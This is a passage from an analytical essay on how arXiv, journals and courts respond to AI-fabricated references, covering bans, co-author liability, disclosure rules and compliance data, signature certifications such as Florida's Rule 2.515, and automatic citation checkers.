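Punishing 5% of offenders might be enough to deter the most careless authors. Suppose a chatbot supplies ten of a paper's references and each has a 6.57% chance of being false, the rate for GPT-5.1's case citations. The paper then has about a 49% chance of containing a false reference. If looking up all ten costs $50 and a paper with a false reference has a 5% chance of being caught, checking is worthwhile when a ban would cost the author more than about $2,000. Many scientists would surely pay more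 than that to avoid a year's exclusion from arXiv. But if a better tool leaves only a 2% chance of a false reference in the whole paper, the ban would have to cost more than $50,000 to make checking worthwhile. Richardson's objection therefore becomes stronger as models improve.

The penalty also matters little to people who can publish elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, told Nature that banned researchers will do that. Dietterich replied that this does not justify letting them post irresponsible work on arXiv. That is a reasonable defense of arXiv's standards, but the ban can do less to improve research as a whole if banned researchers publish elsewhere.

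### Honest mistakes and co-authors

Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for fabricated references, because an author may have copied them from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists. An author who copies such an entry has been careless but may never have used a chatbot. Whether the author used one makes no difference under ACL's rule, but it should under arXiv's, which requires evidence of unchecked AI output. One fabricated reference is weaker evidence of that than a chatbot's remark left in the text.

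Database errors can also make sound references look false. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing-education papers where the listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the reference was correct in the paper and the mistake was in the publisher's data, so a moderator who relied on that data would have blamed the wrong party.

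Some researchers consider a year's ban too harsh for a first offense. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague's view that fabricated references are "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of manuscripts. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers with a few among many real ones, which looks more like ordinary authors not checking. arXiv's announcement sets the same ban for one fabricated reference as for 20. A penalty that increased with the number would better distinguish paper mills from careless authors.

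People who never touched the reference list can also be banned. arXiv's code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for the whole paper, however it was produced. Moderators therefore don't have to find out who added a reference, and a team can't shift the blame to its most junior member. But the rule also creates a lot of risk for people with many co-authors. If 2.59% of papers contain a fabricated reference, the rate that Sakai and colleagues found for 2025, a researcher who signs 20 papers a year has about a 41% chance of signing at least one. If each of those papers has a 5% chance of being caught, the researcher's chance of a ban is about 2.6% a year. These figures assume that the papers are independent.

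Co-authors can protect themselves without each checking everything if one person confirms that every reference exists and the others ask to see the results. However, each may assume that somebody else has checked. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second crew member made no significant difference to error rates. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of fabricated references in larger teams, but they did not assign people to teams, and larger teams may include more experienced authors or use AI differently.

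arXiv makes two exceptions to joint responsibility. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it applies only to people who agreed to be listed, and that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally report to the institutions involved. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the member responsible, though arXiv may suspend that person too.

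### Clean references and unchecked claims

An author can avoid the ban by running a reference checker and deleting whatever it can't find, without reading any of the works that remain. Even the checker may be unnecessary if the author uses an academic search tool that retrieves real papers before writing an answer. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools. His software flagged seven, but all 100 turned out to be real. He stresses that a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it.

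This is the multitask problem that arises when courts penalize invented cases more reliably than misdescribed ones. Removing fabricated references is still worthwhile, since it keeps them out of other people's bibliographies. But it also weakens Dietterich's reason for the rule, because fabricated references expose careless authors only if those authors leave them in. Once software removes them, a clean reference list is little evidence that anybody checked the results. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's screening tools have a short useful life because AI changes and "users react to arXiv measures".

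### How to tell whether the ban works

There is no public count of the authors arXiv has banned. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarizing an article in Nature, reported in October that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references. The outlet gave no number and may have been referring to the announcement of the rule rather than to actual bans.

The audits also do not show how the rate of invented references changed after the ban. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, and the *Lancet* data end in February 2026. Denny and colleagues confirmed 17 fabricated references in papers from a computing-education conference in 2026, up from three the year before, but those papers predate the ban too.

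Researchers could start by repeating Zhao and colleagues' measurement. They could compare arXiv's rate before and after May 14, 2026, with the rate over the same months at an archive that introduced no such ban. Suppose bioRxiv was such an archive and its rate rose by half, from 0.21% to about 0.32%, while arXiv's rose by a fifth, from 0.39% to 0.47%. If arXiv's rate had also risen by half, it would have reached 0.59%, so the ban might have kept the rate about a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been.

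The researchers would need the papers as first submitted, including those that arXiv rejected. Among posted papers alone, the rate of invented references could fall because moderators became stricter, even if authors were no more careful. The researchers should also follow people who submitted both before and after the announcement. Otherwise the rate could fall because the worst offenders were gone, even if nobody else checked more. As with court filings, they could also read a sample of the real references to see whether authors were doing more than removing invented ones.

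The comparison also has to allow for a change in who writes papers. Contaldi (2026), in an analysis that an AI agent carried out under his direction, found that the number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and condensed matter physics. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of fabricated references in papers by single authors and small teams, so this shift could raise arXiv's overall rate and hide an effect of the ban.

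### A limit on the number of papers

The comparison should stop at the end of September, because on October 1 arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions a month. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and has nearly 300 volunteer moderators. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 submissions in October, a total that might have been higher without the cap.

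The cap limits the number of submissions, and a paper full of fabricated references counts the same as a careful one. The cap may encourage slightly more checking, because rejected submissions also count toward it, as its critic Avasthi (2026) notes. If moderators reject a careless paper, its author loses half of the month's allowance. Moderators with fewer papers to read might also catch more errors.

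The cap applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do, but people who write alone cannot. Since solo authors' papers have some of the highest rates of fabricated references, the cap could reduce the number of such references on arXiv without making anybody check more. The effect may be small, though, because the cap does little to restrain people who submit only one or two papers a month, and Contaldi found that about two-thirds of the past year's growth in mathematics papers came from an increase in the number of authors.

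## Rules that require people to declare AI use

A disclosure rule applies to everyone who uses AI, whereas sanctions and bans reach only the authors whose errors somebody finds. Disclosure has become the usual rule in research publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without a declaration, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required a declaration.

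Most Canadian courts and tribunals do not require parties to disclose their use of AI. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found 19 that did and 167 that had no AI policy.

### What authors have to declare

The required declarations range from a single sentence to a list of tools and passages. Macintosh Zheng describes the Canadian rules. In the United States, individual judges often set their own rules in standing orders, which apply to every case before them. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces several of the first such orders, and *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a recent one from Colorado.

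| Who made the rule | What the author must declare |
|---|---|
| Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board | That the author used AI, in one sentence |
| Federal Court of Canada | Which paragraphs contain AI-generated content |
| Alberta Utilities Commission | Which paragraphs involved AI, and how |
| Magistrate Judge Fuentes, Illinois (2023) | Which tool the party used, and how |
| Judge Vaden, U.S. Court of International Trade (2023) | Which program the party used, and which passages it helped to draft |
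| Judge Wang, Colorado | Whether anyone used generative AI, signed by everyone who helped with the draft |

Judge Wang's order also requires a certificate that a human reviewed any AI-drafted text and that the cited authorities exist. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration of AI use even if the author has checked the output. Justice Alan Diner has explained that a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it even after confirming that the cases are real.

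### The case for telling the reader

Authors who know they must declare AI use might check their work more carefully before they hand it in, and readers who see the declaration might check claims they would otherwise have trusted.

Canada's Federal Court relies mainly on the people who read a declaration to check the filing. Paul Crampton, its chief justice until late 2025, told CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that after a declaration, other parties may examine each citation with much greater care, "instead of just assuming" that the case exists and supports the point. Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, made a similar argument in a video the court posted online. According to Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, he said a declaration lets judges and their clerks look into a filing,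 but he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. He also wanted one standard for lawyers whose provincial regulators have different rules.

Research ethicists care more about the scientific record. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) summarizes two of their arguments. Resnik and Hosseini argue that hiding AI use distorts the record by masking who did which parts of the work. Cohen and Moher argue that inconsistent reporting of AI use makes it hard for editors, reviewers and readers to judge how credible the findings are. An accurate account of who did what can be worth having even when every result is right, so the first argument doesn't depend on checking. Cohen and Moher's argument works only if readers see the declaration and use it. Most journals ask for it in the methods or acknowledgments section, but a few ask for it in the cover letter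 or the submission system, where ordinary readers never see it.

### How many people declare

The Federal Court has required declarations since December 2023. By November 2024 it had received two that year, one in English and one in French, and it expected about 24,000 cases for the year. Crampton later put the total for 2024 at "three or four" in almost 28,000 filings. In *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025), he said that very few lawyers had made a declaration so far. He contrasted this with conferences, where more than half the room raised their hands when asked who was using AI.

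A show of hands is a poor measure of how many declarations the court should have received, because some of those lawyers may use AI only for emails, or for suggestions on a draft, which the court's notice exempts. But compliance looks very low on almost any assumption. If 1% of the filings in 2024 contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations, and the four it received would be about 1.4% of that number.

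The evidence from journals covers far more documents but depends on a statistical method for detecting AI writing. He and Bu took the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 and counted the adjectives in them, since language models favor some words much more than people do. They treated the word frequencies in each group of abstracts as a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

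Here α is the share of AI-generated text. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI. If it appears in 3% of a group's abstracts, the best estimate of α from that word alone is 0.2. The estimate from all the adjectives together is the value of α that makes the observed pattern most likely.

This method gives an estimate for a group of papers, not for individual ones. It also can't distinguish a paper that an author wrote and AI polished from one that AI wrote. He and Bu acknowledge that it may count formulaic technical prose, or prose by people writing in a second language, as AI text. It would probably miss AI text if authors edit out the telltale words or use a model whose word choices differ from those of the models used to calculate the AI frequencies. Two other methods gave almost the same trends, but they also rely on word counts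 and so share some of these weaknesses. A commercial detector, which He and Bu ran on 30 abstracts a month, gave results that matched less closely.

By this measure, AI writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without policies, but this is weak evidence that disclosure rules fail. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so the "with policy" group includes papers that predate their journal's policy. More importantly, 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so their disclosure rules can succeed even if AI writing grows as fast there as it does elsewhere.

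He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The share grew from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, they estimate, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies. About 70% of the journals had such policies, so this is roughly what we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure, but 76 papers are too few to be sure.

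The 40-to-1 ratio probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. Ahmetoglu and colleagues note that publishers generally require disclosure only for uses beyond language editing, and He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections. But even if just one in ten of the papers with signs of AI needed a declaration, only about a quarter of those authors made one. A separate review cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues found declarations in around 2.5% of more than 2,000 medical education articles. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used AI somewhere in their research.

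Many students also fail to declare AI use on mandatory forms. In a 2024 study by Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London, 74% of students who used AI did not declare it, according to QS Insights Magazine. This is better evidence of noncompliance than the court's figures, because the percentage covers only students who used AI. However, it comes from one business school when the rules were new, and Gonsalves describes the form as an exploratory step toward a culture of transparency.

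Times Higher Education's *Don't be sorry, just declare it* is more hopeful. It describes a course that encouraged students to declare their use of AI, and reports that the 214 students who took it over two years responded well. But students can like the approach and still leave some of their AI use undeclared, so the Gonsalves figure remains the more useful guide to how many declare.

### Why people stay silent

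Some authors don't know they have to declare anything. Crampton raised this possibility himself, and the court posted its videos partly to explain when a declaration is necessary. The Federal Court requires a declaration when AI's role resembles a co-author's. Diner suggested asking whether AI is doing something the author would previously have done or given to a junior colleague. That test helps when a chatbot drafted the brief, but it helps less when a lawyer asks a chatbot to criticize an argument and then rewrites the argument.

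Other rules are vaguer. Grossman and colleagues ask whether a lawyer must report revising a brief with Grammarly or searching a legal database that uses AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) says that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. Legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer could unknowingly break an order that covers any "use of AI".

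Authors may also forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote and generated ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later, many were wrong about whether particular sentences and ideas were theirs or the AI's, most often when they had mixed the two. An author who writes the declaration months after starting a paper could unintentionally omit a great deal. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that takes authors through their use of AI step by step. In a test with 31 academics, the form produced statements that were more complete and, on average, 127 characters longer, and it did not make the academics less comfortable about disclosing.

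Better forms will not help with people who deliberately hide their AI use, because readers usually cannot detect it. In June 2025 the Federal Court made its first order for a lawyer to pay costs personally over undeclared AI use, which the court noticed only because the lawyer had cited two cases that did not exist. Canadian Lawyer describes another case in which Associate Judge Kathleen Ring inferred undeclared AI use from invented citations. A lawyer who hides AI use but checks the citations therefore runs almost no risk of punishment.

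The first penalty was also only 100 Canadian dollars. For an author with a 10% chance of citing a false case and a 30% chance of detection, the average penalty is $3 for each undeclared brief. The court has since threatened heavier penalties. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* notes that guidelines from June 2025 warn of costs orders for failing to declare, and Crampton said the court would not hesitate to start contempt proceedings. A larger penalty would make concealment riskier for careless authors, but it would barely affect those whose citations are all real.

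Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The finding comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell when disclosure was mandatory, even though following a rule reveals less about a person than volunteering the information.

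Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a sense that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. The loss of trust was even larger when somebody else exposed the AI use, which would be a reason to disclose if exposure were likely. Suppose an author loses L in trust by disclosing and M by being exposed. A self-interested author does better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below L/M. If only a false citation can reveal the AI use, that chance is 3% for the brief with a 10% chance of error. The loss from exposure would then have to be more than 33 times the loss from disclosure for disclosure to be the better choice. With a better model that cuts the chance of error to 2%, it would have to be about 167 times as large.

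The penalty for declaring AI use may shrink as AI becomes ordinary, although Ober reports that even people who knew AI well and used it often had less trust in others who used it. The penalty may also be smaller in litigation, where opposing lawyers are unlikely to trust the author much anyway. The Federal Court has tried to remove part of it by promising that judges will not draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone. That promise doesn't bind clients or opponents, and the court wants opponents to read declared filings more suspiciously. Macintosh Zheng argues that honesty about AI use should never leave a party worse off than silence would, but a rule that works by inviting extra scrutiny can't fully meet that standard.

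### The dispute among courts

The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, announced in December 2024, lets people use AI in court filings without disclosing it, but they must review what it produces. Theis, Goffinet and Jakeway (2025), in *AI Task Force’s great work has Illinois Courts on leading edge*, explain why the task force behind the policy concluded that "disclosure of AI use should not be required in a pleading". The task force thought nobody could draw a clear line around AI, because spell checkers and legal research programs already contain it. It also thought that Rule 137, the state's counterpart to Rule 11, already dealt with false citations, and it did not want to discourage beneficial uses.

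Grossman and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2023, adding that ordering lawyers to describe their use of AI could reveal legal strategy that they are entitled to keep private. The Fifth Circuit later proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had reviewed its output. Lawyers opposed the proposal using the argument about existing duties, and the court dropped it in June 2024. Two years later, the court fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without such a rule.

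He and Bu found that AI writing grew no more slowly in journals with disclosure rules than in journals without them, which suggests that the rules did not strongly discourage AI use. This is only mild reassurance for people who worry that such rules deter useful AI use, because almost everyone ignored the rules, and strict enforcement might deter it.

Other judges have kept their orders. The Illinois policy does not bind judges, and several in the state have required disclosure anyway, according to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). In Colorado, the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Judge Wang to set aside her standing order. He argued that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his private preparation of the case, and amounted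 to legislating from the bench. She rejected all these arguments as "without merit" in April 2026.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that courts can require disclosure of AI use without violating free speech. Courts routinely require statements in briefs, such as word counts, tables of contents and the names of those who funded a friend-of-the-court brief, and they restrict what lawyers may say at trial. The blog considers an AI disclosure rule no different in kind. That seems right, but it settles only whether judges may require disclosure, not whether disclosure does any good.

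Ryan Walter's article in the National Law Review argues that these statements do no good. Someone reckless enough to file unchecked citations has already broken Rule 11, he writes, and will not be deterred by another rule. He adds that a court can discover a missing declaration only after the filing is in the record. As evidence that disclosure requirements aren't working, he cites more than 1,500 American filings in which courts or opponents caught material invented by AI over three years. That total includes filings from courts that require disclosure and courts that don't, so it can't show what effect the requirement has.

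Walter's argument about duties is persuasive as it applies to authors. They must already verify every case, so admitting that a chatbot found one gives them no new duty to verify it. But a declaration also lets opponents know that a chatbot found the cases, which Rule 11 does not require authors to disclose. The value of that information depends on whether readers act on it.

### Whether a declaration leads to checking

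Evidence from a national court, thousands of journals and a business school supports the claim that people ignore disclosure rules. The claim is uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how many authors had to declare AI use, and because most of the evidence comes from places that enforced the rule weakly or not at all. Low compliance also doesn't show that a declaration has no effect once someone makes it. The claim that disclosure doesn't increase checking may also be true, but hardly anyone has tested it.

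There is almost no direct evidence on whether declaring AI use makes authors check their work more or less. He and Bu counted declarations without measuring whether the authors had opened their sources, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues judged how complete the statements were. The nearest comparison is Skitka's flight simulation, where showing the word "Verify" with every instruction made no significant difference. A declaration is a weaker prompt, because it needn't mention verification. It might even reduce checking if authors feel that warning readers makes checking the readers' job. Students in another of Skitka's simulations made more errors when they felt that the computer aid let them off-load responsibility, but nobody has shown that a declaration has the same effect.

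One small experiment suggests that disclosing AI use may lead readers to check more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to read 12 short news articles each, all of which ChatGPT had adapted from published stories. After each article, readers could use a token to see which news organization and headline it came from. The first four articles had no disclosure. For the other eight, some readers saw one line about the use of AI above each article, while others saw a paragraph that described AI's role, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

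| Disclosure | Tokens spent per article | Readers who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed | 0.46 | 28% |

The disclosures may not have caused the increase in checking. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, and Prajod and colleagues had falsely told them that tokens were limited. Readers who were saving tokens would have used more later regardless of the disclosures, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. Only four gave AI as a reason for checking, while 22 gave interest in the topic. The results also exclude six people who missed or didn't read at least one disclosure, even though the researchers had told everyone to read them. Ordinary readers wouldn't get that instruction and would presumably miss more disclosures.

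Seeing a headline is also much less work than reading a court opinion. But suppose opponents responded to a declaration as strongly as these readers did to a single line, so that the probability of detecting a false case rose from 0.3 to 0.4. At a 2% chance of error, the loss needed to make checking worthwhile for the author would fall from $66,700 to $50,000. This improvement may have a drawback, because in the subscription figures the disclosure that prompted the most checking also put off the most readers. Here, too, the numbers are small, and the difference between detailed disclosure and none fell just short of statistical significance.

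A proper test would separately measure how having to declare AI use affects authors' behavior and how seeing a declaration affects readers' behavior. Researchers could give lawyers a research task and a chatbot that invents some cases, tell a random half that they will have to declare their use of AI, and compare how many in each group open the cases the chatbot cites. They could then give the resulting briefs to other lawyers, attach a declaration to a random half, and compare how many of the invented cases those lawyers find with and without one.

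Outside an experiment, authors would decide for themselves whether to declare, which could lead readers to scrutinize the wrong documents. An author who has looked up every case has less to fear from extra scrutiny than one who has looked up none. If careful authors are therefore more likely to declare, the declared briefs will contain fewer errors than the undeclared AI-assisted ones, and an opponent who concentrates on the declared briefs will miss the worst ones. So will an opponent who takes a missing declaration as a sign that AI wasn't used. At the Federal Court, all but three or four filings in 2024 lacked a declaration, so a missing one was almost no evidence that the author hadn't used AI.

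Judge Wang's order partly avoids this problem by requiring a signed statement from everyone, whether or not they used AI. A missing statement then breaches the order, and the clerk can spot it without knowing how the author worked. A careless author who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has to lie. Some still will, and the students at King's left a mandatory form incomplete or filled it in untruthfully.

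Even if every lawyer complies, a bare declaration becomes less useful as more of them use AI. When few lawyers use it, the sentence "AI was used" helps an opponent identify the briefs that most need checking, but it no longer does so once it appears on nearly every brief. A list of the passages that AI drafted, or the cases that it suggested, would still help the opponent decide where to start.

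## Certifying and proving sources at the time of filing

A court can require everyone who files a brief to vouch for the authorities in it, or to supply proof that they are real, without knowing whether anyone used AI. Such a rule needs no definition of AI, and an author can't escape it by hiding how they worked. It also covers mistakes that have nothing to do with chatbots. When Liu and colleagues ran an automatic checker over appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, it found 17 errors, such as "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659. Judges make mistakes too. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that Canada's Federal Court agreed to review the decisions an outside audit had flagged.

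### Florida's statewide promise

Since June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a document filed in a Florida court has represented, by signing, that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida added these words to the rule on signatures in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). The rule applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves, and neither has to write a separate statement.

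A signature in Florida already meant that the signer had read the document, was not filing it for delay and believed there were good grounds for it. The promise about good grounds holds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification, so a lawyer who looks up all 20 cases but misses a false one has still broken it. Read literally, even "216 F.3d" would be a breach. The court can still consider the signer's care when deciding whether to impose a sanction and which one, and it must first give the signer notice and a hearing. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

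A companion order issued the same day displaced local rules on AI. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued orders requiring filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The state's Supreme Court called those orders reasonable, but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations and one statewide rule would better balance the needs of the courts with the interests of their users. Florida courts may no longer impose such requirements, whether by order, policy or practice, but they can still warn filers about AI and about sanctions.

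The Florida court chose a rule that a lawyer can follow anywhere in the state, even though opponents would lose the information that a declaration of AI use would have given them. It did not argue that disclosure fails. The loss was probably small, since so few people declared their AI use to Canada's Federal Court.

The new rule doesn't define "accurately cited". The words most naturally cover the name, number and page of a case, and perhaps quotations from it. Citing a real case that doesn't support the argument might breach only the older, qualified promise about good grounds.

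The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, chose broader wording. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified their filings. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, says the verification must cover whether each authority exists, whether quotations are accurate and whether the cited decisions support the argument. A party that breaches the rule can lose the appeal. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) adds that the court can treat the affected issue as waived. That penalty fits the offense well because the party loses the argument that relied on the false case.

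### Ontario and New York

Ontario has required a certificate in every factum, or written legal argument, since December 1, 2024. According to Mondaq's *Amendments to Regulation 194*, the filing lawyer, or someone the lawyer has authorized, must certify that all the authorities cited are authentic. This applies whether or not anybody used AI. Unlike Florida's promise, the certificate is an explicit statement that somebody has to put in the document. A firm can have an assistant do the certifying, and the certificate doesn't show whether anyone read the cases.

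New York's rules start from the same principle as Florida's but leave more to individual judges. Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, covers every court in the state system. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) says that courts should not prohibit people from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose it, because filers have the same duties with or without AI. Judges may adopt their own rules, and the order encourages them to use its model text.

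Under the model text, anyone who used AI must review the paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. By signing, they certify both that they did the review and that the paper is free of fabrications. A judge who adopts the text therefore has a rule that applies only to AI users, in a system whose policy is not to ask who used AI. In practice, the judge will probably learn of the AI use from a fabricated case, which already violates New York's general rule against frivolous arguments.

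| Rule | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Everyone who signs | The authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Ontario | The filing lawyer or a delegate | The authorities are authentic |
| New York's model text | Signers who used AI | They reviewed the paper, and it contains nothing fabricated |
| Tenth Circuit | Lawyers and people without lawyers | A human verified the authorities and quotations |

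Other states are writing rules specifically for AI output. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a duty to independently verify all citations and evidence that generative AI produces, with sanctions that can end a case. In Pennsylvania, a committee advising the state's Supreme Court is considering a verification rule, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

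### Whether a signature changes behavior

For some years, research seemed to show that where people signed a form could make them more honest. A 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, who solved puzzles and then reported their own scores and travel expenses on a tax form. They earned more if they claimed more. Those who signed a declaration of accuracy at the top of the form cheated less than those who signed at the bottom. In a third study, of 13,488 car insurance customers, those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, or 10% more, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

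Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no such effect in six new studies with 5,794 people. The team included all five people who wrote the original 2012 paper. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about 12 times as many, and found almost no difference between signing first and signing last. The team also pointed out that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before anybody signed, which random assignment should have prevented. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data.

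The failed replication is a good reason not to expect much from moving the signature to the top of a brief. It is weaker evidence on whether to require a signature at all, because nearly all the comparisons were between signing first and signing last. Kristal and colleagues state that they make no claim about signing versus not signing.

The evidence on that question is thin. In *Collective Honesty?*, two of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported their scores, compared with nine of 23 who did not sign. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but if one more signer had over-reported, the p-value would have been about 0.10. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven larger preregistered studies and concludes that written oaths may reduce dishonesty but that the effect is small. A tax experiment in Guatemala, which Kristal and colleagues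 cite, is closer to the case of a lawyer who already signs every brief. All the taxpayers had a signature box at the end of the form, and some also saw a signature prompt before they began. The extra prompt did not increase tax collection.

People who reported their own scores in these experiments knew the truth, so a false report was a lie. A false certificate under the Tenth Circuit's rule would usually be a lie too, but a lawyer who trusts a chatbot can make Florida's promise in good faith. Any effect of signing on honesty should therefore be larger in the Tenth Circuit than in Florida.

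Court certificates also carry penalties, which can deter people even if signing has no effect on their conscience. But lawyers already faced penalties under rules such as Rule 11, and the lawyers in *Mata* had signed their brief. Florida's wording makes a breach easier to prove, because a judge can establish it by comparing the citation with a law report and no longer has to decide whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. That makes a sanction more certain once somebody finds the error, but it doesn't make the error easier to find.

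### Links and attached copies

A court could instead ask for evidence that each case exists. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes a "Hyperlink Rule", under which every citation in an electronic filing must link to an official source or a reputable legal database. To add the link, the filing's author has to find the case, and an invented case has no page to link to. The judge can then open the authority with one click. New York's Commercial Division has allowed judges to require links to legal authorities since 2020.

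The article calls the rule "self-executing", but its model text sets no consequence for a missing or broken link. A court would have to decide whether the clerk refuses the brief, asks for a correction or leaves the matter to the judge. Someone also has to compare the linked page with the citation. A link from "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" would work, although "995 F.2d 348" belongs to another case. If software inserts the links, the author may never open them.

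The model text accepts databases that are accessible to the court, which can include Westlaw and Lexis. An opponent without a subscription might be unable to follow those links. Requiring filers to attach a copy of every case would solve this problem, because the opponent could search the full text for a quotation. But it would make filings much longer, and a copy proves little unless its source is clear, as the opinions that ChatGPT wrote in *Mata* showed. A court that wants reliable proof should therefore ask for a copy with a link or a database's document number, so that a clerk can compare the two.

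### Automatic checks by the court

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest that courts screen citations at or before filing. They point to a tool that Stanford and Los Angeles County developed to screen requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the defendant never responds. They don't specify a procedure for checking citations.

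The author uploads the brief, and the software extracts each citation and splits it into parts, including the case name, the volume and first page, the pages relied on, the court and the year. It then looks up the volume and first page in a database. If the database returns a case with the same name, the citation passes. If it returns a different case, as it would for "995 F.2d 348", the software reports a mismatch. If it returns nothing, the software reports only that it could not find the case. The software can also search an opinion for the words the brief quotes from it.

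The author gets the list of flags and can correct a typing error, withdraw the citation or send in a copy of the case. A clerk with access to commercial databases checks any remaining flags. The judge orders the author to explain a citation only if the clerk can't find the case either.

Much of the technology for the lookup already exists. Hicks describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces an open-source checker that also assesses whether each case supports the document. The students who built it tested it on 26 court filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates. The checker takes about eight minutes per document.

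Letting authors correct errors without penalty would weaken their incentive to check. An author who knows that the court will catch invented cases and return the brief can save the $50 that confirming 20 cases costs in the earlier example. Everyone may be better off if the software checks cases cheaply and well. However, the court would lose a sign that the rest of the brief may be unreliable, just as arXiv does when authors use a checker to delete false references. A court could keep some of the deterrent by offering authors the same tool before they file and penalizing invented cases that remain in the filed brief.

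### What the checkers catch

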